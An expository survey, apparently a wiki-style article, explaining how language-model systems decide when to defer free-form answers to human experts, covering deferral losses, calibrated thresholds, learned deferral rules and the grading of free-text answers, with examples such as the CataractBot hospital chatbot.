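# When language models should defer free-form answers to humans

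## What deferral is and what changes when the answer is free text

In machine learning, deferral means that an automated system hands a question to a person, who then answers it. Here the system is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write its own replies. The person may be a doctor, a lawyer or someone at a help desk. Researchers call whoever receives the question the expert, regardless of how good the reply is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expert can also be a second model. A deferral rule determines, for each question, whether to send the model's answer or ask the expert.

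A patient waiting for cataract surgery wrote to the hospital, "What is the specific sugar level I should maintain before surgery?" *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports this question from the logs of CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot that served patients of an eye hospital in Bangalore for 24 weeks. Suppose the hospital ran a deferral system that sent questions to a person when the confidence signal was below 0.75. The model drafts a reply, perhaps a general range for people with diabetes. A further computation then gives the draft a confidence signal, a number that should predict how good the draft is. Here the signal is 0.6, so the system withholds the draft and puts the question in a doctor's queue. Some hours later, the doctor checks the patient's record and replies with a figure for that patient. If the signal had been 0.8, the patient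 would have received the general range within seconds and no doctor would have seen the question.

The real CataractBot had no such threshold. It sent every answer immediately, marked as unverified, and then asked a doctor or patient coordinator to check it. Seven doctors and coordinators verified about 92% of the responses. Hospitals in the United States and elsewhere have tried something similar in their message portals. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all the machine-drafted replies they used before sending them. Checking everything requires a person for every message, whereas deferral is meant to involve a person only in the messages that need one.

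### Abstention is not deferral

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The refusal can be partial, as when a model declines and then guesses anyway. The definition doesn't cover who, if anyone, answers the question afterwards. In deferral, the human's reply is part of the system's output, so a bad or missing reply counts against the system.

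CataractBot shows that a system can abstain without the patient getting an answer from a human. The bot had no access to medical records, so it answered the blood sugar question with a standard "I don't know", as it did for 9.3% of all medical questions. Doctors also received these questions and could have answered them. But Sachdeva and colleagues found that doctors frequently overlooked questions about one patient's own case, because a correction would not have improved the bot's store of answers or reduced later work. Counting each abstention as a wrong answer avoided would miss that the patient may still have been waiting for an answer.

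Models can also confuse the two. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 400 synthetic healthcare episodes and four permitted actions: answer, ask for clarification, abstain, or escalate to a human. When escalation was correct, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time and escalated 10% of the time. One author determined the correct actions without clinicians. No human took over any case, so the figures measure only which action the model chose.

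### The deferral loss

A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is. Let r be 1 if the rule defers a question and 0 if the model's answer goes out, and let c be the deferral cost, the price of asking the expert in time, money, delay and displaced work. The standard deferral loss for one question is then

loss = (1 − r) × (model's loss) + r × (expert's loss + c)

and a good rule makes its average as small as possible.

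Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the expert's loss in that formula in *Predict Responsibly*. Earlier work on "rejection learning" let a system decline a case for a fixed penalty and did not model what happened next. *Predict Responsibly* replaced the penalty with the downstream decision-maker's own loss and named the result learning to defer. It also proved that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer. If the expert's loss is the same on every question, for instance because the expert is never wrong, it can be included in the fixed penalty, and the two objectives are then equivalent. The paper's example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning sends those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. The paper's experiments used simulated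 decision-makers and yes-or-no predictions.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended this to any number of fixed labels and worked out the best possible rule. When asking the expert carries no penalty, the model should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the model's most likely label. They also found a way to train towards this rule by treating "defer" as one more label. They tested the method on images, chest X-rays and hate speech detection, mostly with simulated experts, though some drew on recorded human labels.

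There are two broad ways to get a deferral rule, and Madras and colleagues describe both. The simpler one leaves a finished model unchanged and puts a threshold on its confidence signal. The other trains the rule on examples that record how both the model and the expert did, so that it can respond to the content of the question. Training takes more work, but it can help in the clinic, where the model may have the same confidence in two drafts while the doctor is expert in one subject and shaky in the other. A threshold on the model's confidence treats those drafts alike.

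Mozannar and Sontag train the model together with the deferral rule. In their toy example, the data fall into two groups, the model can separate classes only with a straight line, and the expert is always right on the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to separate the classes in neither. When the model is trained with the rule, it fits the smaller group and the rule sends the larger one to the expert. Joint training matters less where the operator cannot retrain the language model. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) assume this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, where the way the model answers is fixed and only the rule is learned.

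### The simplest threshold

Suppose that every handover costs the same amount, that every wrong answer costs the same larger amount, and that the expert is never wrong. Let p be the probability that the draft is correct. Sending it costs (1 − p) × error cost on average, and deferring costs the handover cost for certain. Deferring is cheaper when

(1 − p) × error cost > handover cost

which rearranges to

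p < 1 − (handover cost ÷ error cost).

If a handover carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of 4, the threshold for sending a draft is a 75% chance (1 − 1/4) that it is correct. Sending a draft with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the draft should go to the doctor. At 80% the expected penalty is 0.8, so the draft should be sent. If the penalty for an error is ten times that for a handover, the threshold is 90%. Saketos and colleagues arrive at a threshold of the same form for an expert with a queue, but their handover penalty includes the delay each added question causes for later ones, so the threshold drops as the queue grows.

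All this assumes that the signal is a calibrated probability, meaning that answers given with confidence p are acceptable a fraction p of the time. For example, eight in ten drafts marked 0.8 should be acceptable. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that with calibrated confidence, only the threshold above minimises expected cost, and that a constant bias in the confidence raises that cost. If the signal is ten points too high, a nominal threshold of 75% is effectively 65%, and the draft with a 70% chance of being correct is now sent. Such bias is common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on yes-or-no tasks taken from recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

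### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of pricing an autopilot's disengagement, and instead describe a system by two measurable quantities, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate, or the average loss, among the answers it returns. If a clinic receives 1,000 messages and the model answers 800 of them, 40 incorrectly, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the signal is useful, also lowers selective risk.

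Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off in *Pinocchio*. They trained a small model to estimate whether other models' answers are right, and applied it to 1,006 answers, about 55% of them correct, to medical and scientific test questions. The questions mixed multiple choice with open answers, and no human took part. The last column below is calculated from the two before it, with a penalty of 1 for a handover and 4 for an error, assuming an expert who is never wrong.

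| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 19.3% | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 13.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 10.4% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 34% | 7.7% | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 4.1% | 0.77 |

In the table, cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.7, close to the 75% that the formula gives, although it hardly changes between 0.6 and 0.9. Sending every question to the expert would cost 1 per question, and sending every draft to the patient would cost about 1.8. A threshold of 0.7 lets through drafts with up to a 30% chance of being wrong, but most are safer than that, so the selective risk is only about 10%.

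At a given coverage, selective risk depends on how well the signal ranks good answers above bad ones. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three copies of one model vote on multiple-choice medical questions and used their degree of agreement as the signal. At 80% coverage, 10.2% of the retained answers were wrong when the signal came from votes cast before the copies read a shared report, and 15.5% were wrong when it came from votes cast afterward. Both signals ranked the same answers. Selective risk leaves out the other 20% of questions, where accuracy depends on the expert.

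### What free text breaks

Almost everything above depends on what "the answer is correct" means. With a fixed list of labels this is clear, because one label is right and p is the probability that the model picked it. Free text can have many correct answers. For example, another patient asked CataractBot for "light yoga postures" suitable after surgery, and a dozen different replies could be right. A common way to estimate confidence is to have the model answer several times and measure how often the answers agree, but this can give too low an estimate when many answers are correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) illustrates a case in which all the sampled answers are correct but differ so much that the estimated confidence falls to 0.3. With a threshold of 75%, the question would go to the doctor unnecessarily. Grouping answers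 by meaning before counting, as *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) proposes, handles differences in wording but doesn't help when the replies recommend different postures that are all suitable.

A written answer can also be partly right. The staff who checked CataractBot corrected 18% of its answers, and about three quarters of those corrections added new information, so many of the drafts were probably more incomplete than false. Using the same penalty for every error fits such drafts badly, because leaving out one precaution is a different failure from recommending the wrong eye drops. The natural fix is to grade each answer's quality from 0 to 1 instead of marking it right or wrong, and to compare the model's expected grade with the human's.

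A program can grade a multiple-choice answer without dispute by checking the letter, but free text has to be graded by a person, a program or another model, and each makes mistakes. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact matching against a reference answer rejected 42% of correct open-ended answers. Such errors also affect the deferral rule. On a small pilot sample of 141 answers, the adjustments to confidence that looked best under exact matching improved on the raw confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Under human labels, the same adjustments were worse than the raw confidence by 0.103.

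Human graders can also disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases when grading a large set of medical conversations against written criteria. So an estimate that a draft has an 80% chance of being acceptable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom, and a signal calibrated to one grader may be miscalibrated for another.

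The remaining assumption is that the expert is always right. Saketos and colleagues stipulate this, and in the tasks of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju the human's recorded choice is correct by definition. Only the simple threshold requires this assumption. Madras and colleagues wrote the general deferral loss for experts who may be biased or inconsistent. With fixed labels, one can check the expert against an answer key. But a doctor's reply to a patient is also free text, so the same imperfect graders have to grade it.

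The grade would probably not always be high. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, object that most work on learning to defer assumes an expert of constant reliability, whereas people's performance shifts with fatigue and cognitive bias. The handover may also do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. In the CataractBot deployment, different doctors gave conflicting recommendations. A senior surgeon decided which of the checked answers should enter the bot's store, rejecting 85 and accepting 205, of which the surgeon edited 104. Some edits may only have made an answer more general, so the number of edits doesn't measure error, but the edits do show that one expert rewrote text another had approved.

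If the expert can be wrong, the threshold for deferring falls, even when answers are simply right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model's draft is correct and q the probability that the doctor's reply is correct. Deferring costs the handover plus (1 − q) × error cost, so the model should defer when p is below q − (handover cost / error cost). With a handover cost of 1 and an error cost of 4, the threshold is 75% for a doctor who is always right and 65% for one who is right nine times in ten. If the doctor is right on only 70% of one kind of question, the threshold for those questions falls to 45%, and the model should send some drafts that are more likely wrong than right.

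## Deciding by comparing the model's expected grade with the human's

The comparison between the model's chance of being right and the doctor's also works when an answer can be partly right. Each chance becomes an expected grade, the average grade the answer would receive given everything the system knows before it decides. Let m be the model's expected grade on a question, h the human's, and c the deferral cost in the same units. If the loss of an answer is 1 minus its grade, sending the model's answer costs 1 − m on average and deferring costs 1 − h + c. Deferring is cheaper when

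h − c > m

so the system should hand over a question when the human's expected grade, less the deferral cost, exceeds the model's. The average loss over many questions is the average of the losses on each, so taking the cheaper option every time gives the lowest average that any rule with the same information can reach. When grades can only be 0 or 1, m and h are the probabilities p and q from before, and c is the handover cost divided by the error cost. Stating c in units of grade sets an exchange rate. With c = 0.05, the operator would accept an answer 0.05 worse to spare the human one question.

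Suppose a model receives two questions. Question A depends on a patient's record, which the doctor can open but the model can't. Question B is too vague for anyone to answer well.

| Question | Model's expected grade | Human's expected grade | Human's grade less the cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The rule defers A and keeps B, for a total of 0.85 + 0.55 = 1.40. A confidence threshold of 0.60 instead keeps A, where the model's expected grade is 0.70, and defers B, for a total of 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15. That is worse than keeping both (1.25) or deferring both (1.30). No threshold can match the rule, because any threshold that defers A also defers B.

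Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the same rule for a cascade, in which a small model answers some inputs and passes the rest to a larger one. They also showed that each wrong decision loses exactly the gap between the two options. In the example, the gaps are 0.15 on A and 0.10 on B, which add up to the 0.25 that the threshold loses. A wrong decision on a near-tie therefore loses little, so rough estimates of m and h are good enough in those cases.

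### When a confidence threshold is enough

A threshold on the model's expected grade does as well as the full rule if sorting questions by m puts them in the same order as sorting them by m − h. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that this holds when the expert is equally good on every question but can fail when the expert is a specialist. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a small general classifier and a larger one trained on all the dog pictures but only 2% or 4% of the others. The threshold sent the larger model non-dog pictures, which it classified poorly. A rule that also used the larger model's confidence sent it the dog pictures and was more accurate for the same number of deferrals.

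Their second case resembles question B. They gave random labels to some classes of picture, so that neither model could do better than chance on them. The small model had low confidence on these pictures, so the threshold deferred them to the larger model, which couldn't identify them either. In both cases the expert was a larger model and the answers came from a fixed list.

### When an average hides harm

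An expected grade can hide a rare, serious failure. For example, two drafts about medication after surgery can both have an expected grade of 0.8. One always earns 0.8 because it is correct but leaves out a detail. The other earns a perfect 1 in 80% of cases, but in the remaining 20% it tells the patient to stop a drug they need and earns 0. If the doctor's replies always earn 0.75 and handing over subtracts 0.05, the doctor's net grade is 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the rule sends both drafts.

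A loss that separates them adds a penalty for harm:

loss = (1 − grade) + k × (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0)

With k = 2, the steady draft has an expected loss of 0.2 and the risky one 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6. The doctor's reply has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so the steady draft goes out and the risky one goes to the doctor. Any k above 0.5 leads to the same two decisions. The general rule is unchanged except that each side's expected grade now falls by k times its probability of harm, including the human's, since doctors can also give dangerous advice.

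Choosing k means deciding how many mediocre answers are as bad as one dangerous one. At k = 2, a harmful answer has a loss of 3, equal to the combined loss of fifteen answers worth 0.8 each. Estimating the probability of harm is probably harder. If a certain kind of draft is dangerous once in 200 cases, several hundred graded examples may contain only one or two dangerous drafts.

Squaring the shortfall from a perfect grade also separates the two drafts, giving expected losses of 0.04 and 0.20. The expected squared shortfall equals the square of the average shortfall plus the variance of the grade, so spread adds to the loss. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) derives a related rule for models that predict numbers. The expected squared error of the best possible prediction equals the variance of the outcome, so the system should decline to predict wherever that variance exceeds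 the penalty for declining. But squaring penalises all spread, including harmless variation between good and excellent replies.

Another option is conditional value at risk, which *RAIL* (2017), a paper on training agents to imitate experts, defines as the expected loss above a given level of confidence. The steady draft loses an average of 0.2 over its worst fifth of outcomes, and the risky one loses 1.0. An operator who wants to limit this average across a clinic can't treat each question separately, because the worst fifth of the clinic's outcomes can come mostly from a few kinds of question. The harm penalty avoids this problem because the total loss is still a plain average over questions.

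### Learning the rule from graded examples

Nobody knows m and h for a new question, so the system has to learn the rule from past questions that both the model and the human answered, with a grade for each answer. Those grades contain errors, and human quality is hard to estimate, but we assume for now that the records are reliable.

A small network can compute a score s for each question, with the system deferring when s is zero or less. The usual training method can't directly minimize the average deferral loss, because it makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss, and the deferral loss provides no such direction. The loss jumps when the score crosses zero but is otherwise unaffected by small changes in the score. For example, lowering a score from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the loss the same because the system still uses the model's answer.

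A surrogate loss is a smooth substitute that training can follow. For a single expert, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, use

surrogate = (human's loss + c) × Φ(s) + (model's loss) × Φ(−s)

where Φ is a function that falls as its input rises, such as log(1 + e^(−s)). The first term pushes the score up, towards keeping the question, with a force proportional to the cost of deferring. The second pushes it down in proportion to the model's loss. With this Φ, the two forces balance at

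s = log[(human's expected loss + c) ÷ model's expected loss].

The score is negative exactly when h − c > m. For question A it is log(0.15 ÷ 0.30) = −0.69, so the system defers. For question B it is log(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20, so the model answers.

Bayes consistency is the general form of that agreement. A surrogate has this property if lowering its average to the minimum over all possible rules also lowers the average deferral loss to its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag gave the first such surrogate for deferring to an expert, which generalises the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

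One small network can express far fewer rules than "any conceivable rule" covers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) raises this objection, which affects methods in use. Mao's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), recounts a finding by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues that minimising the surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag may fail to find a rule that makes no errors, even when the available set contains one.

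An H-consistency bound is a stronger guarantee that applies to the set of rules actually in use (H stands for this set, the "hypotheses"). It limits how far a rule's deferral loss can be from the best in the set, given how far its surrogate loss is from the best. For the logistic Φ above, Mao and colleagues prove a limit that shrinks with the square root of the surrogate gap, so making that gap 100 times smaller makes the limit only 10 times smaller. The bound also contains correction terms, which vanish when the set includes the best possible rule.

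Neither guarantee covers training on limited data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its result does not assert that training a network on finite data reaches the optimum. It also assumes that questions and experts stay the same after deployment. Jitkrittum and colleagues encountered this problem with limited data in a variant of the dog experiment, where the larger model had trained on 8% of the other pictures and its errors were harder to predict. A learned rule fitted the training images but did badly on new ones, even though its network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

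### Real-valued losses and a model that stays fixed

Most of this theory was developed for fixed labels, where "defer" can be one more label. A model that predicts a number has no list of labels to add it to. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) observes that such a model's output also lacks a measure of confidence. Mao and colleagues therefore use two separate functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to defer and to which expert. Their results hold for any loss with an upper limit. The thesis extends the same approach across classification and regression.

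The surrogate above uses only the two losses, not the answers. It should therefore also apply when the loss is 1 minus a paragraph's grade, or the version with a harm penalty, instead of the squared error of a number. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Mao and colleagues tested only numerical predictions.

They compare training the predictor and the deferral function together, which they call single-stage, with a two-stage method that trains only the deferral function for an already trained predictor. For a language model, the two-stage method means collecting the model's and the human's answers to the same questions, grading both, and training a small network on the resulting pairs of losses, without changing the language model's weights.

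The table gives the mean squared error of the whole system on three standard datasets. The training loss included a penalty for each consultation, and the experts were other trained models.

| Dataset | Model alone | One expert, two-stage | One expert, single-stage | Three experts, two-stage | Three experts, single-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.35 | 19.15 | 18.83 | 10.06 | 8.64 |
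| Housing | 22.72 | 16.24 | 15.17 | 14.87 | 14.80 |
| Concrete | 120.20 | 114.11 | 105.01 | 37.51 | 38.46 |

Training the two functions together usually gave a slightly lower error than keeping the model fixed, but most of the differences on these datasets are small next to the variation between the three runs. Still, with a fixed model, a good deferral rule can only send weak answers elsewhere, not improve them. The two-stage bound reflects this limit because it is the sum of two terms, one for how far the fixed model is from the best predictor and one for how far the deferral function is from the best rule.

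The surrogate is also inconvenient in practice because its training loss includes c, the penalty for a handover. If the doctors get busier and c doubles, the operator has to retrain. Jitkrittum and colleagues avoid this by training a small network to predict the expert's correctness minus the model's, and deferring when the prediction exceeds c. The operator can then change c without retraining. For graded answers, the network would predict h − m.

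Both approaches need the human's answer to every training question, including those the model handles well. With several experts, each must answer every question. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed by consulting at most one expert per training example. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules that the data have not yet eliminated. For each example, it picks an expert at random and consults that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about the case. It gives less likely consultations more weight to correct for the sampling. On classification datasets, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. Nobody seems to have shown a similar reduction with doctors writing free text.

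The rule should compare the model's grade with the grade of the answer the user receives, which may be an edited version of the expert's. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may be worth the fee only after the bias is subtracted. Their method learns such corrections while it learns whom to ask, and on four streams of numerical data it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged. It needs the true outcome after every prediction, which a clinic answering messages seldom sees. A written reply also has no numerical bias to subtract, although an editor who always adds the same missing warning is making a similar correction.

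### Question answering with spans of text

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2024) applied the two-stage method to text in *Learning-to-Defer for Extractive Question Answering*. In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and marks the span of the passage that answers the question. An answer consists of a start position and an end position, and the loss counts how many of the two are wrong. This is closer to choosing from a list than to free writing, since the model can't paraphrase and an extra word at the end counts as an error.

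The first experiments used SQuADv2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. The main model was ALBERT-Base, a small language model whose answers matched the reference exactly 78.9% of the time. The experts were two simulated specialists, a simulated expert who is always right, and a larger model, ALBERT-XXL, so no people took part. The last column below shows the calculated score if the system deferred the same share of questions at random.

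| Expert | Expert's exact match alone | Share deferred | System's exact match | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated specialists | 54.4% and 46.3% | 37.7% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| Simulated perfect expert | 100% | 26.7% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Simulated perfect expert | 100% | 50.9% | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 85.9% | 25.3% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 85.9% | 49.9% | 82.2% | 82.4% |

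The specialists were much worse than the model overall, yet deferring to them raised its score by two points. The rule had evidently learned which questions each of them could answer. When it deferred 73.3% of decisions to them, the score fell to 57.0%. With the perfect expert, the rule was a little better than chance at finding the model's errors. With ALBERT-XXL it was no better than deferring at random, so the whole gain came from using a stronger model more often. (In these experiments the system could take the start of a span from one source and the end from another, so the comparison with random deferral is approximate.)

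The success with specialists comes from a favourable test. Montreuil and colleagues used a language model to group the passages into eight clusters and made each specialist always right on three of them. A rule built on another language model could probably recognise those clusters easily. Real doctors' strengths are unlikely to be so clearly separated, and they also make mistakes within their specialty.

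A revised version of the paper adds SQuADv1, an earlier set without unanswerable questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It makes Llama-3.2-1B the main model and the two ALBERT models the experts. It also combines the scores for start and end so that one source supplies the whole answer. On 3,000 test questions from each set, the models alone had these exact-match scores:

| Model | SQuADv1 | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA |
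|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (main model) | 49.9% | 35.0% | 41.3% |
| ALBERT-Base (expert) | 84.2% | 77.1% | 86.6% |
| ALBERT-XXL (expert) | 89.4% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The ALBERT models had trained on these tasks, while the Llama model worked from a few examples in its prompt. ALBERT-Base also needs less than a tenth of the Llama model's computation for an input of the same length. Deferral is an easy decision when the expert is better and needs less computation, unlike in a clinic, where the expert's time is scarce. The finding that the deferral function can be tiny does carry over. It had 4.4 million parameters here, compared with 1.24 billion in the main model.

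Token-level methods, such as the one in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025), apply a similar surrogate to each piece of an output instead of to the whole answer.

### Learned rules against plain thresholds

Training a deferral rule takes paired answers, grades and repeated runs, so it ought to beat an uncertainty threshold, which needs none of these. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this on detecting glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. The answer is yes or no, and about 3% of their 101,442 images showed the disease. They compared two learned-deferral methods with five ways of measuring uncertainty. For the images each method did not defer, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes. If a method defers the right images, this figure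 should rise as it defers more.

On new images from the same collection, both learned methods improved at first as deferral increased and then got worse, one beyond about 15% deferral and the other beyond about 40%. The two-stage method had learned to defer mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not the classifier classified them correctly. Small changes in the deferral cost greatly changed how many images the methods deferred, and each change required retraining. For three of the uncertainty measures, including the classifier's own output probability, accuracy rose as deferral increased. Another common measure, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, got steadily worse as deferral increased.

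Wundram and Baumgartner blurred images or added noise to simulate data from outside the training domain, and the learned methods became less reliable. Lowering the deferral cost should make a method defer more, but it sometimes made the one-stage method defer less. On noisy images, the two-stage method consistently deferred cases that the classifier had got right. Only two uncertainty measures still worked under noise. The better one was SWAG, which draws several versions of the network from the last part of training and measures how much they disagree. The other gave values so close together that a usable threshold would have been hard to set.

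This is good evidence that learned deferral can be fragile. It also shows that a consistency guarantee secures little in practice, because the one-stage method used a loss that is both Bayes-consistent and able to find a perfect rule when one exists. It is weaker evidence against comparing the model with the human, because the experiment included no human answers. Both learned methods trained with a fixed deferral cost, as if the doctor were equally good on every image. Under that assumption, a learned rule can at most equal a threshold on accurate confidence. Wundram and Baumgartner note that they tested only two learned methods on one dataset.

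Where the expert's quality did vary, Jitkrittum and colleagues found that learned rules could handle a change of domain better than a threshold. They trained two image classifiers on data in which some classes had 500 pictures each and the others 50, then tested them on the same number of pictures from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so a learned rule sent it more of those pictures. Only the class frequencies changed between training and testing, which is a much milder shift than a new kind of image. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a different camera, none of their classifiers was accurate enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral methods.

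## How a free-form answer is graded, and what grading errors do

A deferral rule learns from past answers and their grades, so mistakes in the grades carry over into the rule. If the grader passes too many weak answers about eye drops, the rule will send too few questions about eye drops to the doctor.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest graders need a reference answer that a person has written or approved. Suppose the reference is "You can stop the eye drops after four weeks". Exact match returns 1 if the draft is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the draft's words that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the draft. The draft "Keep using them for a month" is right but gets 0 on both measures. The draft "You can stop the eye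 drops after four days" shares eight of its nine words with the reference and gets a token F1 of 0.89, although a patient who followed it would stop treatment weeks too early.

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another, so it can match "a month" with "about four weeks". Its mistakes depend on which direction the grader tests. If the grader checks only that the draft implies the reference, a draft that gives the right period and then adds "double the dose if you miss one" passes. If the reference must also imply the draft, that draft fails, but so does one that adds a useful warning. Both tests reject a correct answer that differs from the reference, such as a suitable yoga posture that the reference doesn't mention.

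A general language model can also compare an answer with the reference answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to accept any answer with the same meaning as one of the references, even if it was longer or contained extra explanation. With this rule, the model can accept correct answers that are worded differently, but it could also accept answers with errors in the extra text.

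### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge, usually a language model, takes the question, the draft and a criterion and returns true or false. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the formula that turns these verdicts into a grade:

grade = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

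A rubric can give harmful statements negative weights. Suppose one gives 5 points for the right period, 3 for telling the patient to check before stopping and 2 for listing warning signs, and subtracts 6 for advice to double a missed dose. A draft that gives the right period, tells the patient to check and advises doubling a missed dose scores (5 + 3 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.2. If the rubric had no item for doubled doses, the same draft would score 0.8. Rubric scores are therefore too high for answers with unforeseen errors and too low for answers that are good in ways the rubric doesn't list.

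A judge's grades can also depend on whether it checks the rubric's criteria together or one at a time. Zhang and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on medical and scientific answers with the majority verdict of three stronger models, not with human verdicts. When a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, checked all the criteria in one call, it became more lenient. It passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those that the answer didn't meet. The shift was larger for criteria near the start and middle of the list. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. An operator who batches the criteria to save money may therefore raise the grades of bad answers without noticing.

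A judge can also score an answer without a rubric or a reference, using only the question and the answer, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual practice is to take the most likely one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) took the probability-weighted average instead, which predicted the preferred answer better in 92 of 120 comparisons. The average also separates answers that would otherwise tie, which helps a deferral rule that has to compare 0.6 with 0.7.

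Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B answered that Chad is the North African country with a plain green flag, but the reference answer was Libya. The judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted the answer, stating that Chad's flag "is indeed a single solid green rectangle". Models from the same family may share such factual errors.

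Running the same judge several times reveals little of its grading error. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, had three judges score the same outputs. The scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between ten runs of one judge. On faithfulness to the source text, one judge gave an average of 0.898 and another 0.823.

Model judges also tend to use too little of the scale. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the spread of judges' scores was about 69% of the human spread on a relatively objective criterion. If every difference shrank to 69% of its true size, a human advantage of 0.07 would be measured as 0.048. With a deferral cost of 0.05, the rule would leave the model to answer a question that should go to a human. Stretching the scores would correct this. But on a different dataset, the typical judge used only 45% of the human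 spread, and its scores had almost no relation to the human ratings, so stretching them would not help.

### Ratings by experts

An expert rater reads the question and the answer, perhaps with the patient's record, and gives a score or a verdict. Experts can recognise a correct answer that no reference or rubric covers. But a rating may reflect the expert's satisfaction with an answer more than its accuracy.

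*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-stage study with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the unblinded stage, each physician put five dilemmas from their own practice to three language models, and the physicians rated the 75 responses on a five-point scale. In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas. Trained researchers prepared four responses to each, three with the models and one by searching the literature by hand, all in the same layout, length and style. The physicians rated these without knowing how each had been produced.

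The median rating of the models' responses was 4.0 in both stages (p = 0.90). This doesn't show that knowing the source has no effect, because the questions and the people operating the models also changed between stages. In the blinded stage, physicians rated the handwritten responses higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

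More worrying for grading, about 65% of the citations from one model, GPT-o1, did not exist, yet this had no visible effect on satisfaction. Across the models, correlations between satisfaction and citation quality were weak and inconsistent. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure clinical accuracy, and an answer with invented references can still give sound advice. Still, training a deferral rule on such ratings would do little to make it send a person the answers that contain invented references.

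### What a grading error does to the rule

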